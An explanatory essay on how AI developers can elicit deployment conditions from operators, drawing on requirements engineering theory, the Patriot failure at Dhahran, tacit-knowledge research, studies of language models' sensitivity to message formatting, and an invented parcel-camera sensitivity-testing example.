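# How AI Developers Can Learn Deployment Conditions from Operators Before Failures Occur

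## What a deployment condition is and how an unreported one causes failure

A deployment condition is a fact about the place, people, inputs, equipment or routine of use that can change how well an AI system works. The make of scanner in a hospital can be one, and so can a night shift's habit of never switching a machine off. The developer, the organisation that builds or adapts the system and decides how to test it, has to know these facts to judge whether the system will work where it will be used. Often only the operator, the person or organisation that runs the system there, knows them. Elicitation means getting information from people who have it by asking them, watching them or having them write it down.

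"Operator" has other meanings in AI, which causes confusion. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the EU AI Act uses the word for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, which is nearly everyone in the supply chain. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act uses a collective term so that it can set common provisions for all these parties while keeping separate duties for each role. The Act calls the organisation that uses a system the "deployer" and the one that develops it the "provider".

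AI companies use the word "operator" in their own way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses it for the companies and individuals that access the models through its programming interface, typically to build products and services. An operator in this sense may be far from where its product is used, and Anthropic notes that it often isn't watching the conversations as they happen. If a business builds a triage tool on Claude and sells it to a clinic, the business is the developer and the clinic is the operator for the purpose of finding out deployment conditions.

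### How a correct program can still fail

Software engineers faced the problem of unreported conditions well before machine learning became common. Most of them learn about it from "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Requirements engineering is the work of establishing what a system has to achieve and in what surroundings. Zave sums up the paper's message about requirements by saying that the environment is "not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

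Zave and Jackson separate the machine, which is the computer that the developer will program, from the environment, which is the part of the world the machine is supposed to affect. They then sort what a developer writes down under three letters. R is the requirement: what the customer wants to be true in the environment. S is the specification: what the machine must do at its boundary with the environment, in terms of the signals that pass between the two. K is domain knowledge, or domain assumptions: what is true of the environment whatever the machine does. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of course definitions drawn from the paper, marks the difference by grammatical mood. K is indicative and states facts, while R and S are optative and state wishes. The three belong together in one line:

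K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ reads "entails". If K is true of the environment and the machine does what S says, then R follows, and nobody needs any further fact to deduce it. (Other writers put E or D where Zave and Jackson put K.)

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of control software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo's requirement, R, is that nobody enters without paying and everybody who has paid can enter. The software can't detect that a person has entered. It receives a signal when a coin drops and another when someone pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism. The specification, S, can therefore only describe coins, pushes and locks. Showing that S satisfies R also requires facts about the turnstile, namely that a visitor can't enter without pushing the barrier and can't push it while it is locked.

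*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) moves the turnstile to a public park and adds assumptions that are easier to overlook: the fence is too tall to jump and too deep to burrow under, the power never fails, and the coin slot has room for every coin. These assumptions need not appear in the code. If the fence has a hole, people can walk in without paying even when the software locks and unlocks the turnstile without error.

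In every such case, the entailment holds only if K is true. If K is false, a machine can meet S exactly without guaranteeing R. R may still hold by luck if no one happens to find the gap, which is one reason a false assumption can remain in a working system for years.

Godfrey and colleagues also use a real accident, taken from Jackson, in which an aeroplane overran the runway on landing after its avionics blocked the pilot's attempt to engage reverse thrust. The requirement was that the aeroplane could engage reverse thrust if, and only if, it was moving on the runway. The computer could not sense this directly, so the specification allowed reverse thrust if, and only if, the wheel sensors were sending pulses. This relies on two assumptions, that the sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and that the wheels turn exactly when the aeroplane is moving on the runway. But the runway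 was wet, and the aeroplane slid on a film of water without its wheels turning. The sensors therefore sent no pulses, and the software withheld reverse thrust, as specified. Landings on dry runways would not have revealed the fault, however many there were.

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) distinguishes failures of this kind from programming errors. The result may be a disaster even if the hardware performs correctly and the software satisfies its specification. Jackson attributes these failures to the requirements work, particularly to faulty reasoning about the environment or faulty approximations to it.

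*Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) quotes Zave and Jackson's conditions for calling requirements work finished. They require proof that K and S together entail R, and that K and S do not contradict each other. They do not require proof that K is true, but somebody has to check "informally" that each statement in K is true of the environment, which in practice usually means asking people who know the place.

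An assumption that the reasoning depends on but nobody has written down is worse than a false statement in K, which such a person can at least see and correct. A strict proof would expose the missing assumption, since the deduction would fail without it, but few projects attempt one. Lavazza and Morasca (2021), in *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development*, observe that developers hardly ever prove even that a program meets its specification, and rely on testing and inspection. In an informal argument, people can assume something as ordinary as a dry runway without noticing.

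A developer also cannot write down everything about the environment. Jackson warns that any general statement about it may have an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases. The description must fit the environment as it will be once the system is running, and a new system changes people's habits in ways that are hard to predict. The developer therefore has to choose what to include. Godfrey and colleagues advise weighing how likely each assumption is to fail against how serious the consequences would be. They give the example of a traffic light, which needs electricity to operate safely. They judge power cuts rare enough to ignore in Ontario, where they teach. Where cuts are frequent, the specification might call for a backup battery to flash the lights red in all directions. The same junction with the same requirement can need a different specification depending on how often the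 power fails, which any resident could tell the developer.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's control computer ran conventional software, not AI, so the role of a single deployment condition is easier to follow than it would be in a trained model.

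According to the US General Accounting Office's investigation of the failure, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the designers planned for a war in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. They expected each battery to move around to avoid detection and to run for only a few hours at each location. In the Gulf, the Army generally placed batteries in permanent positions to defend fixed sites against missiles flying at about Mach 5. Alpha Battery, which was guarding Dhahran Air Base, had been running continuously for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

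Running time mattered because of how the system followed a target. After the radar detected an object, the computer predicted where the object would be next and set a "range gate", an area of the sky in which to look for it. It filtered out whatever lay outside that area. The prediction depended on the object's velocity and the time of the last detection. An internal clock counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and the computer then converted the count to a real number with only 24 bits of precision. Each conversion lost a little. The loss grew with the count, and the range gate drifted away from the target. GAO gives the size of the drift:

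| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | Target off centre by 20 percent |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | Shift of about 50 percent: tracking fails |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | Target far outside the gate |

The 20 percent figure came from Israeli data. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, a battery would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for about 100.

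GAO's account fits Zave and Jackson's formula well, although GAO does not use it. R is that the battery tracks and intercepts an incoming missile. S is that the computer uses velocity and time to work out where the radar should look next, and processes only what appears there. K includes the statement that no battery runs for more than a few hours before someone restarts it. The clock error stays too small to matter as long as that statement is true, which it was not at Dhahran.

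The arithmetic needs a correction, which also bears on whether the software met S. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out that a slightly slow clock should have done no harm. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times carry nearly the same error, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of it, leaving about 0.0001 percent of the interval. But while adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting the time, and they did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the error no longer cancelled. Skeel arrives at the same 0.3433 seconds for 100 hours, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre.

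So there was a programming slip, and the case is less pure than the wet runway. Whether one blames S or K depends on whether the specification was meant to hold for runs of any length. Running time still decided whether the slip did damage. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, and GAO says that a restart every few hours would have eliminated significant shifts. (It might not have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.)

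In this case, the Project Office was the developer, and the crews and their commanders were the operators. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the office received the Israeli data showing the 20 percent shift after 8 hours. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical because they assumed other users did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not use the data to calculate how long a Patriot could run before it became useless, which would have taken only a simple proportion. On 21 February the office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. Officials told GAO that they had seen no need for more detailed guidance because they presumed no crew would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail. The corrected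 software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Anyone at Alpha Battery's site could have found out how long the system had been running, and the Project Office could have calculated how running time affected tracking, but nobody put the two facts together. Asking each battery how many hours it had run since its last restart would have shown that the presumption was false. If the warning had included the figure of 20 hours, a crew could have seen that it applied to them.

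The developer could have learned how the Patriot was being used from recorded data, without anyone having to ask. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders declined to use portable ones because they believed the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use them and passed the data to the US Army. The US decision seemed reasonable, since a battery that shuts down during an attack is useless, but it deprived the developer of its best source of information about how the system was behaving in the field.

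The Dhahran case shows the harm a condition can cause when it does not reach the people who could act on it, but it is much weaker evidence about why the condition didn't reach them. GAO does not say whether the crews thought running time was irrelevant or whether anybody asked them about it. Operators leave out facts for several reasons, often because a fact seems too ordinary to mention, but GAO's account does not show which reason applied at Dhahran.

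### What changes when the system is learned

Somebody could have written down the Patriot's assumption about running time. Lavazza and Morasca, who apply Jackson's version of the formula to systems with a machine-learned part, think that for conventional software in general, a good domain expert should in principle be able to describe the relevant part of the environment correctly. They acknowledge that mistakes happen and cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because of an inadequate description of its possible horizontal speeds.

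That expectation fails from the start with a learned system. Lavazza and Morasca argue that developers turn to a learned model because they cannot describe the environment well enough. If anyone fully understood how the features of a tomography scan relate to the features of a tumour, a programmer could write the rules without training a model. Instead, the developer has a collection of scans that is a very small subset of all the scans the environment could produce. The developer trains the model on that subset and hopes it will also perform acceptably on the much larger set of scans it was not trained on. It usually does, to a degree, but the entailment no longer holds, because the environment can always produce an input that the sample did not represent and that the model handles badly.

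In Zave and Jackson's terms, K now includes, roughly, the assumption that inputs at the place of use will resemble the training and test data in every respect that affects the model. This assumption is broad, and nobody can list all the respects it covers. Suppose that every scan in the collection came from one make of scanner. The model's accuracy may then depend on the make, though no one chose or documented that dependence. If the developer took the test scans from the same collection, a high test score is no evidence that the model will work on scans from other makes.

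Developers try to record their assumptions, with mixed success. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 machine-learning practitioners, including engineers, data scientists and managers, about how they identify and handle assumptions, and had them comment aloud on passages from the documentation of three large language models. The researchers found that practitioners dealt with assumptions reactively and recorded them vaguely. They chose the participants from volunteers in online AI communities, most of them in richer countries, so the study can't show how common the problem is. It does offer one reason assumptions go unrecorded. Leaving out a feature or a source of text rests on the assumption that the omitted material is not needed, but the person making the choice may never think of it as an assumption, so somebody else has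 to infer it afterwards.

A developer could list every choice it made and still not know which facts about a hospital or a road affect the model. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that the conditions in which a learned component actually works differ from the ones people write down for it. People describe conditions in human terms, such as road layout and weather, while the model processes arrays of numbers. Fog and rain are hard for a human driver but may not be equally hard for an image classifier. Conversely, the paper includes a picture in which an object-detection model has labelled street art on a building as a bus, a mistake few people would think to guard against.

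This makes it risky to have the operator report whatever seems important and the developer test it. A radiographer may know that the department replaced its scanner last spring but have no way of telling that the model is sensitive to the change. The developer can test whether the model is sensitive to scanner make, if someone thinks to, but doesn't know which scanners the department owns unless told. Neither can fully rely on experience, because it has taught them what is difficult for people, which may differ from what is difficult for a model.

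Ryan and McDermid would put more effort into probing the model itself to find its real limits. They worry that written operating limits, which many safety standards now call for, can create false confidence. In their short position paper, they say they are unsure how feasible the probing would be. Even if it works, someone at the place of use still has to say whether the conditions there fall inside the limits.

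Failures in the field are also harder to diagnose in a learned model than in conventional software. When conventional software fails, there is in principle a mistake to find in the program, the specification or the assumptions. Lavazza and Morasca point out that a learned model normally gets some cases wrong, even within the data its developer collected. A missed tumour may therefore mean that the hospital differs from the training data in some way nobody reported, or it may be one of the errors the developer expected. A single case will rarely show which, so the developer needs to learn from the operator what was different about the hospital.

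## Why operators leave out facts that matter

An operator can know a fact, be quite willing to share it, and still never mention it. Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2014), in *An Exploratory Study of Topic Importance in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, describe how this happens. The person being interviewed doesn't consider the fact important, and the analyst, who asks the questions on the developer's behalf, doesn't bring up the fact or any topic close to it. Either of them could have prevented the omission. (The researchers write about "stakeholders", the requirements engineer's word for anyone with an interest in a planned system, which includes the people who will operate it.)

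### Five reasons for saying nothing

At least five causes of these omissions lie with the operator. An interviewer can look for signs of each in how the operator answers, but the signs are imprecise because different causes can produce the same omission.

Operators may leave out a fact because it seems irrelevant to the question. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers expect each other to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (the maxim of quantity) and to keep to what is relevant (the maxim of relation). If a developer asks a radiographer which scanner the department uses, the make and model are a full answer, and it would be odd to add that the night shift never switches the machine off. But following the maxims well depends on knowing what the listener needs, and the radiographer has little idea what an AI developer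 needs.

*'Tacit knowledge'*, Gourlay's review of how researchers have used that term, retells a case from Boiral's research on environmental management in industry. Workers who unloaded butane knew that it leaked, but did not know that the leaks were significant until they had safety training. Interviewers can recognize this lack of awareness when an operator answers a question briefly, correctly and completely, then says much more once told what the answer is for.

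People also leave out what they think the listener already knows. Linguists call the knowledge that speakers assume they share "common ground", and *Requirements elicitation* (Sutcliffe and Sawyer, 2013) uses the idea to organise its review of elicitation research. Relying on common ground is sensible among colleagues because it spares them long explanations. It goes wrong with an outsider, partly because people find it hard to imagine not knowing something they know, a problem called the "curse of knowledge".

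Assumptions about the system itself can go unstated in the same way. For example, a ward manager might ask for a tool that lists "today's patients" and assume everyone knows that the ward's day starts at the seven o'clock shift change. Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2012), in *Context-Driven Elicitation of Default Requirements*, call such assumptions "default requirements" and offer a checklist of question types for bringing them out. An interviewer may also spot them through unexplained abbreviations, phrases such as "the usual way", or surprise at being asked what a word means.

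When a task becomes habitual, people can leave facts out of their account of it without making any judgement about the listener. Gourlay mentions experienced typists who can't put the keys back in their places on a keyboard, although they must once have learned where each one was. Doctors diagnosing a familiar illness stop using the biomedical knowledge they learned as students, but can recall it when a quick decision doesn't work. People describing a habitual task tend to give a smooth, general description with few steps ("you just log in and check the list"). They may remember more details when the interviewer asks about a day when something went wrong.

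Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Gourlay cites a lime kiln operator who broke off an interview because the kiln didn't "sound right". The operator gave no description of the sound when pressed later. People in this position often point, imitate, or tell the interviewer to come and listen.

Some operators withhold facts on purpose. Burnay's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Information Elicitation for Decision Making in Systems Engineering* (2016), treats the obstacles to disclosure as filters. Some are innocent, such as not knowing what information the other side wants, but others are less so, such as having little commitment to the project, or treating a fact as strategic and not trusting the person who asks. Fear can also keep people quiet. If nurses share one login because logging in separately takes too long, they can't tell the developer without admitting that they broke the rules.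 A sign of deliberate withholding is an account that is detailed everywhere except at one point, where the person recites the official procedure or asks who will read the notes.

Interviewers should be slow to assume that an omission is deliberate, though. Boiral also describes a foreman who could tell that dust in the factory exceeded the permitted level when he could no longer see the hands of a clock across the room. Gourlay finds no suggestion that the foreman or the butane workers wanted to hide anything, although the foreman might have had reasons not to volunteer what he knew.

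### Mismatched salience

The sociologist Harry Collins studied the related problem of why one group of scientists can make an experiment work while another group with the same published instructions cannot. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that nobody can put, or has put, into formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions. It distinguishes five kinds and applies them to a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat.

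Requirements engineers have a similar list, which they reached from a different direction. Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The missing combination is the "unknown known", which in requirements work means something that a customer knows and the analyst does not find out. The customer may withhold it in four ways, and these line up fairly well with Collins's five kinds:

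| Collins's kind of knowledge | Why B doesn't have it | Nearest form of unknown known |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | A guards a trick of the trade, or the journal has no space for it | The customer withholds it deliberately, for some advantage |
| Mismatched salience | A and B focus on different variables, so A doesn't tell and B doesn't ask | The customer withholds it by accident, perhaps without realising its value |
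| Ostensive | A can show it or point to it, but words, diagrams and photographs don't convey it | The customer tries to share it but can't articulate it |
| Unrecognised | A does something a certain way without realising that it matters | The customer doesn't realise they hold it |
| Uncognizable | A does it without knowing how, as people do when they form sentences in their native language | The customer doesn't realise they hold it |

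The lists agree that people sometimes keep secrets, overlook the value of what they know, lack the words for it, or don't know that they know it. The categories match least well near the bottom of the lists. A customer can know that they do something a certain way without knowing that it matters, so some unrecognised knowledge is closer to the accidental form. Collins reports a disagreement about whether uncognizable knowledge is a separate kind, since some people expect science to explain all such abilities eventually. He thinks the answer makes no practical difference to experimenters.

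A more useful difference is that the unknown known describes the state of one person, the customer, while Collins's mismatched salience describes a relation between two people, A and B. A difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and each person has learned to watch some of them. A doesn't realise that B needs to hear about a certain step, and B doesn't know the right question to ask. Neither is being secretive, and A could state the missing fact in a sentence.

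A developer of a scan-reading model thinks about image resolution and disease prevalence, while a night-shift radiographer thinks about the queue. If the scanner runs hot after days without a restart and its images change slightly, the radiographer may not mention the missed restarts because nobody has said they matter, and the developer doesn't know to ask about them. The Patriot's running time at Dhahran could have gone unmentioned for the same reason, although the official account doesn't establish that it did.

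Collins's remedy is social contact, which he says brings out concealed and ostensive knowledge. Mismatched salience also resolves itself when A and B watch each other work. Unrecognised knowledge can pass from A to B without either noticing, because B picks up A's habits. His example is Stradivarius, whose apprentices learned to use his varnish long before anyone recognised why its characteristics mattered.

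An apprentice can make a good violin by absorbing the right habit, but a developer who absorbs a hospital's habits during a week there still has to write a test, which requires the fact to be in words or data. Collins was also writing about scientists who mostly wanted each other's experiments to succeed. His account of concealment covers tricks of the trade and details left out because journal articles are short, but not employees who are afraid of a manager.

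### Which topics people raise, and how much trust they want

Knowing the causes is not enough to predict which subjects operators are likely to leave out. Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2014), in *What stakeholders will or will not say*, studied this problem for ordinary business software. They interviewed IT professionals and identified 30 topics that an elicitation interview might cover. They then asked business people how likely they would be to share information on each topic spontaneously, and asked students the same about the requirements of a social network website. From the answers they drew an "Elicitation Topic Map", a diagram of how readily people raise each topic, which analysts can use to decide which topics they need to prepare questions on.

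Burnay and Snoeck (2017), in *Trust in Requirements Elicitation*, list the six topics at each end of the scale:

| Most likely to come up unasked | Least likely to come up unasked |
|---|---|
| Why the organisation needs the new system | The users' level of power in the hierarchy |
| The company's financial and IT strategy | The relationships between users |
| Who will use the system | Best practices in the customer's business |
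| The departments and teams in the company | Laws and standards that apply to the business |
| The locations where people should have access to the system | The measures of the system's success |
| The company's history | Specific facts about the customer |

The left-hand column is close to what a manager might cover at the start of a presentation. Much of the right-hand column is what people in a workplace learn in their first months and then stop discussing. We would expect this pattern if people leave out their common ground, although a ranking of topics can't show why anyone left something out.

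Finding locations on the left is only partly reassuring for an AI developer, because someone can name three wards that will use a triage tool without describing any deployment conditions. None of the twelve topics covers the physical state of the place or the quality of the inputs, which isn't surprising, since the IT professionals who supplied them had ordinary information systems in mind.

Another difficulty with the method is that the researchers had to name a topic to ask people whether they would mention it, and naming it gives people a cue. Someone who would never have thought of industry standards in a real interview may see the words in a questionnaire and decide that the topic would probably have come up. The map therefore records people's predictions about what they would mention, and may understate how much they leave out.

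A fact is left out only if the stakeholder doesn't mention it and the analyst doesn't ask. A follow-up study, *Towards a Model of Topic Relevance during requirements elicitation* (2015), therefore combined the earlier stakeholder ratings with ratings from 50 IT experts in Belgium of how important and relevant they found the topics. The topics to worry about are those that neither side thinks important, because neither will bring them up.

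Burnay and Snoeck then asked how far trust explains what people disclose. They surveyed 35 business analysts and 22 stakeholders at two Belgian organisations, one running IT projects for federal institutions and the other for university campuses. For each of the twelve topics in the table, stakeholders rated how much they would want to trust an engineer before sharing information, and analysts rated how much they would want to trust a stakeholder before collecting it. The scale ran from −3 (total mistrust) to +3 (total trust).

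Stakeholders did not require much trust. Their average was −0.11 overall and zero or lower for nine of the twelve topics. Burnay and Snoeck conclude that people are willing to share most information with any engineer, trusted or not, except on sensitive matters such as finance and corporate strategy.

Together with the topic map, these ratings suggest that distrust and silence are often separate problems. Stakeholders would discuss laws and standards with an engineer they trusted relatively little, yet this is one of the topics they are least likely to raise. Distrust therefore doesn't explain their silence well, and a direct question would probably get them to talk. In contrast, they say they would want more trust before discussing financial and IT strategy, but would also be likely to bring it up. Only worker relationships and measures of success require relatively high trust and are also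 unlikely to come up unasked, so an interviewer may have to deal with both problems on those topics.

The analysts wanted more trust than the stakeholders did, 0.42 on average. This matters because a fact can also get lost after the operator mentions it, if the analyst doubts the source and leaves it out of the notes. Elsewhere in the survey, analysts gave an inconsistent stakeholder a score of −2.23, close to the bottom of the scale. That seems harsh on people who work in variable conditions, since a night worker whose story changes between two interviews may be describing two different nights.

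All these figures measure how much trust people said they would need. The study didn't measure what they disclosed, so it can't show that people tell more to analysts they trust more. The samples were small, and the analysts gave the questionnaire to stakeholders in their own projects, who may have been on better terms with them than most. None of the topics involved mistakes or broken rules, where fear would matter most. Burnay and Snoeck call the research early and advise caution in applying it elsewhere.

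### When the model reacts to details that people ignore

The causes of omission described so far also apply to ordinary software, such as a payroll system. Learned models add another cause because, as Ryan and McDermid point out, what is difficult for a model may differ from what is difficult for people. Operators judge relevance by what would confuse a colleague or cause problems in ordinary software, such as a missing date of birth. A detail that has never done either will seem too trivial to report, even if it could affect the model.

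Text messages from patients are a good example. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) started with 61 summaries of cancer patients, each paired with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each text in nine ways meant to preserve the clinical facts. Some alterations added spelling errors, extra whitespace or exclamation marks, or put the text all in capitals or all in lower case. Others changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the patient sound unsure or more dramatic. Four language models then answered questions about whether the patient should manage the problem alone, come in for a visit, or receive further clinical resources.

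Advice on self-management changed the most. Compared with the unaltered texts, typing errors increased the rate at which that advice changed by about 7 percentage points, extra whitespace by 6.4, and dramatic language by 12.9. Recommendations about visits and resources changed less. For resources, extra whitespace changed the rate by only 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. But extra whitespace also made the models more likely to recommend less care, and it led to about 7 percent more errors for female patients than for male patients. Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a visit a patient needs does much more harm than recommending an unnecessary one.

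The results for typing and whitespace are better evidence than those for tone. Gourabathina and colleagues made the typing changes with fixed text-replacement rules, which can't affect anything else. For the tone changes, they had the smaller version of Llama 3, one of the four tested models, rewrite the texts. Its dramatic rewrites lengthened the average cancer text from 115 to 132, so some of the effect attributed to tone could come from the added content.

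Operators are misled about relevance only if people are also steadier than the models, and there is some evidence that they are. *The Medium is the Message* did not compare the models with clinicians, but MIT News reports that the researchers' follow-up work found that the same changes to patients' messages did not affect clinicians' accuracy. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) allows a direct comparison because clinicians and models answered the same three questions about the same altered cases, and the clinicians did not see the models' answers.

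Suppose a clinic's website inserts blank lines into every message a patient submits. The receptionists have seen this thousands of times and no longer notice it. If a developer asks them whether anything is unusual about the messages, they will honestly say no.

The four models were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, all now old. A current model may well ignore extra whitespace, but it could still react to something else that its operators consider routine. *Same Facts, Different Updates* examines one possibility, whether a model can see its own previous answer. The researchers asked models to divide a medical resource between two people, then presented the same case with one extra sentence about a patient, sometimes with the earlier answer in view and sometimes without it. They report that this set-up affects how models behave. In a hospital, whether the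 model sees its earlier answer could depend on whether staff open a new session for each decision or leave one running all day, which few people would think to tell a developer.

This situation is worse than the one Collins described. When A's experiment works, B knows that whatever makes it work is somewhere in A's laboratory. Before a model goes into a new hospital, it's possible that nobody knows which of the hospital's habits will affect it. The usual advice to explain the purpose of a question helps less here, because the developer can't explain a sensitivity that nobody has discovered. The receptionists can still report the blank lines, but only if somebody asks how the messages look on the screen before having a reason to think it matters.

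### How much of this is tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is only part of the reason operators leave out facts that matter, although writers on elicitation often treat it as the problem. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we know more than we can tell". If operators left facts out only because they couldn't put them into words, interviews would be of little use, and developers would have to learn about deployment conditions mainly by spending time on site.

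Gourlay thinks researchers have stretched the term "tacit knowledge" too far. Leaving aside the knowledge of groups, he finds six uses of it. Some researchers apply it to people who can do something but can't explain how, and others to people who have a feeling about a situation that later events may or may not confirm. It also covers what experts once learned from books and no longer think about, knowledge that comes from biology, and knowledge that comes from culture. In the sixth use, one person knows something and could say it, but another person doesn't know it.

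That last use includes the butane workers, the foreman with the clock, and a retired worker who knew where a factory had buried hazardous waste. Gourlay objects that nothing about such knowledge is tacit. The workers could describe it, and perhaps had not done so only because nobody had asked. The managers simply did not know it. He would keep the term for cases where someone's behaviour clearly depended on knowledge they did not know they had.

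Gourlay's second objection concerns cases at the opposite extreme. In an earlier study by Collins of scientists building a type of laser, the length of one electrical lead turned out to be critical. People who followed the traditional design used short leads, and Collins says they knew tacitly that the leads had to be short. Gourlay replies that they had no idea the length mattered, so calling this knowledge stretches the word's meaning. An observer who infers hidden knowledge from a successful result has no independent way to check the inference.

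This is partly a disagreement about definitions, since Collins's version of "tacit" explicitly includes what people have merely not set out. But with the laser, anyone with a ruler could report the length of the lead, yet nobody knew that it mattered. The same is true of the blank lines in the patients' messages, so a developer who asks operators for "important" facts is asking them to pick out facts whose importance they don't know.

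In *Eliciting tacit knowledge about requirement analysis with a Grammar-targeted Interview Method (GIM)*, Zappavigna and Patrick (2010) argue that Polanyi's remark about tacit knowledge relies on a folk theory of language, which overlooks patterns that speakers use without noticing. In her thesis, *Eliciting Tacit Knowledge with a Grammar-Targeted Interview Method*, Zappavigna (2007) proposes replacing the remark with "we tell more than we realise we know".

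The clearest of these patterns is nominalisation, which turns an action into a noun. Someone who says "we performed a system evaluation" reduces several actions to two words, and the listener can't tell who did what. Asking "How do you evaluate the system?" turns the noun back into a verb. The operator might answer that the team interviewed users and tested the system's performance, and the next question can then be about "performance".

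Patrick and Zappavigna-Lee (2005), in *Explicating Tacit Knowledge Embedded in Nominalisation*, tried this with four people at an Australian media organisation who were working on replacing its content management system. Each month for four months, an experienced systems analyst interviewed each of them as a consultant normally would. Within a week, a second interviewer, trained to ask questions that unpack nouns, interviewed the same person. Answers in the second interviews contained significantly fewer nominalisations.

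That result is weaker evidence than it seems. The second interviewer's questions were designed to turn nouns into verbs, so fewer nouns in the answers mainly show that people went along with the questions. The researchers did not count the new facts in the answers. That style was also always used second, by a different interviewer, so practice or the interviewer's personality could explain some of the difference.

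Zappavigna's argument about grammar also works much less well for facts people never bring up than for knowledge they compress when they speak. An attentive interviewer who hears a phrase like "system evaluation" can notice that something is missing. If the radiographer never mentions the night shift's machine, the interviewer has no phrase to ask about.

The word "tacit" therefore covers several problems, and a developer who treats them all alike will waste effort. If nobody has asked about a fact, the developer can ask a specific question instead of spending a week on site. If the operator knows something but can't describe it, such as the sound of a kiln, the developer needs to hear it or record it. If the operator is afraid, asking again may make things worse, and it would be better to change who hears the answer and what they can do with it. If nobody knows that a fact matters, the developer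 has to collect it anyway and test the model with it.

Asking directly is often the easiest way to find out which problem one has. If the person answers straight away, the knowledge was not tacit in Gourlay's stricter sense. If the person does not answer, the reason is less clear. When pressed about the sound, the kiln operator also said it was "nothing an engineer would believe", and Gourlay leaves open whether the operator could not explain it or saw no point in trying.

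## Deciding which conditions to ask about

Operators often give useful answers to direct questions, but the developer has to think of the questions first. It already has much of what it needs to do this, because it knows where its training data came from and can run the model as often as it likes to see which conditions make it perform poorly. If the developer does this work before the first interview, the operator doesn't have to guess which facts matter for an unfamiliar model.

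The following example of a parcel camera is invented, including all its details and numbers. A developer has trained a model to spot damaged parcels. A camera above a conveyor belt photographs each parcel, and the model flags those that look torn or crushed so that a worker can remove them. A delivery company wants to install the system at its depots.

### What the data and the test set-up held constant

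The developer starts by listing everything that stayed the same while it collected its training and test data, because the test score can't show how the model would perform if any of these conditions changed. In the invented case, the developer took 60,000 photographs at one depot, on weekday day shifts in May and June. It used one make of camera at one height, with the ceiling lights on and the belt moving at 1 metre per second. Most of the parcels were brown cardboard boxes.

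Conditions that never varied during data collection are hard to notice in the data. File records help with some, such as the time of day and the exposure setting. For others, the developer has to ask whoever collected the data. For example, an engineer may remember wiping the lens every morning before starting, and no depot has committed to doing that. Looking at a few dozen pictures from another depot also helps, even if someone took them on a phone.

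### Sensitivity tests

Most of the constants on the list won't matter, and sensitivity tests help find the ones that do. A sensitivity test changes one feature of the input or setting, without changing the correct answer, to see whether the model's output changes. A torn parcel is still torn in a blurred photograph, so if the model flags the sharp version and passes the blurred one, the blur changed the output.

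For the invented parcel camera, the developer takes 2,000 photographs of damaged parcels that it kept out of training, blurs them by increasing amounts and counts how many the model misses:

| Length of blur (pixels) | Damaged parcels missed |
|---|---|
| 4 (as in the training data) | 5% |
| 6 | 7% |
| 8 | 18% |
| 12 | 41% |

Trouble starts somewhere between 6 and 8 pixels. No depot supervisor can report blur in pixels, so the developer has to work out what would produce it. A moving parcel smears across the picture while the camera's shutter is open, and the length of the smear is

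b = v × t × r

where v is the belt speed in metres per second, t is the exposure time in seconds and r is the number of pixels per metre of belt. In the training data this was 1 × 0.004 × 1,000, or 4 pixels. A belt running at twice the speed gives 8 pixels, and the model then misses more than three times as many damaged parcels. The developer therefore needs to know how fast each depot runs its belt.

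The formula also gives a reason to ask about lighting, which seems unrelated to blur. Many cameras keep the shutter open longer in dim light. With half the light, this camera doubles its exposure to 0.008 seconds, and the smear is 8 pixels even at the ordinary belt speed.

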